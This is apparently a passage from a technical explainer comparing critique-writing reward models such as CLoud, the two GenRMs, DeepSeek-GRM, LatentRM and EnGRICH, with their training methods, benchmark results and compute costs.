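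BaseReward is a classic reward model. It improved on the previous best overall accuracy on VL Reward Bench by 14.2% and on the previous best result on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark by 11.9%. It came second on a third benchmark. It is also much faster, because the other two models must write text before giving a verdict. The three models were trained differently, so their scores can't isolate the effect of writing a critique. The two that write critiques differ by more than 20 points, which shows that other factors have a large effect on the result.

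## How does CLoud relate to LLM judges and generative reward models?

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper with DeepSeek's CLoud baseline, sorts reward models by what they output. Scalar models output only a number. Generative models output only text, from which a program extracts the verdict. The paper calls CLoud semi-scalar because it outputs both a critique and a number. The paper also separates pointwise models, which score each response individually, from pairwise models, which only pick a winner.

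| Output | Scores each response | Picks a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Classic reward model | PairRM |
| Semi-scalar | CLoud | LLM judge scored by the probability of its verdict |
| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM | LLM-as-a-judge |

PairRM outputs one number for a pair of responses, and the number's sign shows which response is better. DeepSeek-GRM is the reward model that DeepSeek compared with CLoud. LLM-as-a-judge is in the right-hand column because judges are usually told to pick a winner, though a developer can also tell a judge to score each response.

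The column doesn't show whether a model reads the responses together. Unlike CLoud, DeepSeek-GRM reads all of them at once, so it can compare them in its critique before scoring each one with a whole number from 1 to 10.

Researchers also disagree about which models are semi-scalar and which are generative. Some models write out their reasoning and then use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. DeepSeek classes these as semi-scalar, but the models' developers call them generative because the score comes from the language-modelling head.

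### What the reward head adds and what it gives up

A reward head's finer scores can separate two responses that would get the same written score. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generative model to rank responses correctly with its written scores. They also trained a reward head, starting from the same 4B model, to rank the responses from exactly the same preceding text. The reward head's rankings were markedly more accurate.

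Judges can recover some of this precision. DeepSeek's judge scored 67.6 overall when it voted over eight samples, and 68.1 when the voting also used token probabilities.

In exchange, CLoud gives up a written verdict. A judge's text includes its decision, even if the reasons for it are poor, while a CLoud critique can contradict the score. CLoud's criteria are also harder to change. Adding a request for brevity to the prompt might change the critique, but the reward head learned from the training pairs how much each kind of complaint matters, and it would probably need new pairs to give length more weight.

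### Close relatives from 2024

The simplest way to give a reward model a critique is to have another model write it. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere did this in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, both in training and at test time. They trained their reward models only to score, using 5,000 human preference pairs with critiques attached. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised average RewardBench accuracy by 16 points for a reward model built on LLaMA-2-7B and by 14 points for one built on a 35B base model. Critiques by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the smallest of the six critics, made the 7B reward model worse.

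This is some evidence that the content of a critique matters, not just the extra computation from the added text. But GPT-4 Turbo also has knowledge that a 7B model lacks, so these gains are a poor guide to what a model can achieve by critiquing responses itself.

The benefit also shrank as the preference data grew. With critiques from Cohere's 103B model Command R+, it had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs. The benefit lasted longer with better critiques, since training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still beat training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Critiques didn't help a 35B model that already had a lot of preference training. CLoud's original experiments started from base models, the type that benefited most in this study.

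*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenRM, a model without a reward head. GenRM writes a step-by-step check of a solution and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 written checks. GenRM is trained entirely by next-token prediction, both to check solutions and to write correct ones.

In one example from the GenRM paper, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. He also gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being checked treats $10 as the price of the pair before the discount, so it counts $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A classic verifier gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while GenRM identified the wrong step and gave an average score of 0.0015. Using GenRM to choose among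 Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of grade-school math problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

GenRM's training critiques had an advantage over CLoud's. The model that wrote them had access to a correct solution, and the researchers discarded critiques that reached the wrong verdict. This may help explain why GenRM catches the kind of error that both CLoud models missed in the algebra problem. However, this method requires problems with known answers, while CLoud can learn from preferences about any kind of response.

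*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024), from the company SynthLabs and Stanford University, describes a second model called GenRM. This 8B model compares two responses in writing and names the better one. It judged each training pair several times, and was then trained to make judgments with the right verdict more likely and those with the wrong verdict less likely. The final verdict is a majority vote over 32 judgments.

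On pairs like those in its training data, this model only matched a Bradley-Terry model, at about 74%, but it did much better than the Bradley-Terry model on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 87.2% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than random guessing. Both kinds of model had done well on held-out UltraInteract pairs, so this result supports the suggestion that written reasoning helps most when the responses are unlike the training data.

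Mahan and colleagues also found independent support for CLoud's on-policy training. A version of their model trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% for one trained on its own reasoning. A version trained on GPT-4's reasoning in the first round and its own in later rounds scored 78.3%. So imitating a stronger model's reasoning can make a reward model less accurate even if it has no reward head.

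In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that CLoud needs a stronger model to write its first critiques. Their method, Critic-RM, which first appeared in November 2024, removes that need and keeps a numerical score. The model writes its own critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and joint training then teaches the model to critique and to score. They report accuracy gains of 3.7–7.3% over standard reward models and LLM judges.

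| Model | Who writes the critique | Source of the score | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's model | Another LLM | Reward head | Scoring |
| CLoud | Itself, after imitating a 405B model | Reward head | Critiquing and scoring |
| Google DeepMind's GenRM | Itself, after imitating filtered critiques | Probability of "Yes" | Critiquing, verdicts and solving problems |
| SynthLabs' GenRM | Itself | Majority of written verdicts | Reasoning that leads to the right verdict |
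| Critic-RM | Itself, with a filter for training | Reward head | Critiquing and scoring |

In 2025, MM-RLHF brought the two-head design to images and video. Zhang and colleagues weighted the critique and scoring losses equally. Training on their annotators' short explanations didn't improve the model much, so they had GPT-4o expand them. As in Cohere's experiments, the quality of the critiques made a large difference.

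### Rewarding critiques that lead to the right choice

Unlike CLoud's training, reinforcement learning can favour critiques that lead to better scores, because the model writes several critiques and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) suggests that this can matter a great deal. It compared ways of training a 4B judge of creative writing that started at 60.0% accuracy. Imitating a 32B model's reasoning raised accuracy to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. The correct labels came from another AI judge, which agreed with people's votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, so the 4B judge may partly have learned that judge's biases. The comparison also didn't include a model like CLoud, in which preference labels train the reward head but not the critiques.

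DeepSeek-GRM applies reinforcement learning to general requests. Given a prompt and some responses, it writes principles for judging them, critiques the responses by those principles, and then scores them. The model receives a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, it learns the format from its own outputs, after the researchers remove those with wrong scores. Without the principles, the overall result drops from 69.9 to 67.5.

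Liu and colleagues also wanted a model that improves when it writes more critiques. DeepSeek-GRM scores 67.9 overall with a single sampled critique, and adding up the scores from 32 samples raises this to 71.0. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, since the model already reaches 69.9 if it always picks the most probable next token. The gain is still much larger than CLoud's, perhaps partly because each sample can start from different principles and so reach a different score.

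DeepSeek's best result, 72.8, uses a second model to predict whether each critique led to the right choice, and the vote counts only the half it rates highest. This second model is a scalar reward model, so the full system, like CLoud, includes a trained network that reads critiques and outputs numbers.

DeepSeek-GRM remains weaker than both CLoud and the scalar models on problems with verifiable answers, scoring 59.8 on PPE correctness, or 60.4 with 32 votes. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the problem and response, while a model that has to check the work in writing needs stronger reasoning. They found that a reference answer or longer reasoning helped.

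### LatentRM: critiques that help the reward head

LatentRM, from July 2026, is CLoud's closest successor. It keeps the reward head, but rewards the critique generator when its critique helps that head rank responses correctly. Lee and colleagues, at Peking University and Tencent, built it from two copies of a 4B model. The first copy, the generator, reads the prompt and all the responses, sets out criteria, then writes an evaluation and a score for each response. The second copy, which has the reward head, reads the generator's text and outputs its own score for each response at the point just before the written score.

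Take a pair of responses, and write r⁺ and r⁻ for the reward head's scores for the better and worse one after it has read a critique. The critique's reward is:

reward = log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

For pairs of responses, LatentRM uses CLoud's Bradley-Terry loss with the sign reversed. CLoud uses this loss to improve scores for a fixed set of critiques, while LatentRM also uses it to improve the critiques. To rank more than two responses, LatentRM uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry.

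Suppose the generator writes three critiques of the same pair (the real system writes eight), and with each critique as input, the reward head gives the correct preference a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. The rewards are the logs of these probabilities, −0.11, −0.51 and −0.69, which average −0.44. Training makes the first critique more likely, because its reward is above the average, and the other two less likely. The reward head is trained on the same critiques, and both parts are then trained on newly written ones. This removes the mismatch caused by CLoud's fixed set of critiques.

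Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three alternatives built on the same 4B model and trained on the same data. The scalar model scores responses without writing anything. The generative model is trained with reinforcement learning to rank responses by the scores it writes. The multitask model adds a reward head to such a generator, but training still rewards the generator for its own written ranking. Lee and colleagues tested all four models on PPE correctness and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle differences in content and ignores differences in style.

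| Model | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The two models with both reasoning and a reward head do best on both tests. On PPE correctness they beat the generative model by about eight points, which is good evidence for combining the two, as CLoud does. LatentRM's special reward adds much less, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

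The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret because that model rated each response separately, while the other three received the responses together. Some of their advantage could therefore come from comparing responses, which CLoud can't do either.

These results also seem to conflict with DeepSeek's, where CLoud did worse than a scalar model on PPE correctness. The base model may explain much of this. On PPE's mathematics pairs, the 4B model got 89.0% by writing evaluations, before any training as a reward model. The trained scalar model got 76.1% and LatentRM 92.7%. A model that can already solve the problems benefits more from working through them in text. Writing didn't help on PPE's tests of instruction following, where the scalar model got 64.1% and LatentRM 55.4%.

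Lee and colleagues also used each reward model to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which the CLoud paper did not do. After 100 steps, an AI judge compared the chatbots' answers, with a correction for length. The chatbot trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model and 56.9% against the untrained chatbot. It won 51.5% against the one trained with the generative model and 52.0% against the one trained with the multitask model. The comparisons used 200 prompts from each of five test sets, so the standard error is roughly 1.6 points and the last two results are close to a tie. LatentRM's chatbot did worse than the multitask model's on safety and adversarial prompts, perhaps because these made up a small part of the training data.

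### Rewarding critiques that people would agree with

LatentRM rewards a false criticism as much as a true one if it pushes the reward head towards the right ranking just as reliably. Rewarding only the verdict has a similar problem, because it also reinforces bad critiques that happen to accompany a correct verdict.

EnGRICH, from October 2026, addresses this with human critiques. Li and colleagues had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with a critique by a person. From these they trained a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and another to check which of them a critique covers. If a critique gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its quality is:

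q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of q if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong, so a good critique can't make up for a bad verdict. The helpers can also list points for the other 48,000 pairs, and the finished reward model works without them.

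A 4B model trained this way averaged 69.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for one rewarded only for its verdict and format. For a 12B model, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. The critiques also improved. When Li and colleagues removed q from the 12B model's reward, the share of correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 17% to 26%.

The gains carried over to training a chatbot. The chatbot's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with EnGRICH as the reward model but fell to 83.7 with the verdict-only reward model. EnGRICH compares responses in pairs and has no reward head, so we can't tell from these results whether more accurate critiques would also improve a CLoud model's scores.

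### The cost of writing every critique

The extra time critiques take matters most in reinforcement learning, where a chatbot can't learn from its responses until they have scores. If each of the 100 steps in Lee and colleagues' experiment covered 128 prompts with four responses each, the reward model had to score 51,200 responses. CLoud would write a separate critique for each response, which comes to about 15 million tokens if a critique averages 300 tokens. LatentRM can evaluate all four responses to a prompt in one text, but that text was limited to 8,192 tokens in LatentRM's own training.

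Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model's slowness is an obstacle to using it in reinforcement learning. Writing eight critiques in parallel takes little longer than writing one, but it uses about eight times the compute for generation.

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce how much text the model writes. E-GRM reasons in text only when it is uncertain, which saves the most computation when many of the comparisons are easy. Z-Reward distils written reasoning into a model that scores responses directly, so the reasoning adds computation during training but not during scoring. If such a model can match the one it learned from, developers may need critiques only for training and could go back to scoring in a single pass.
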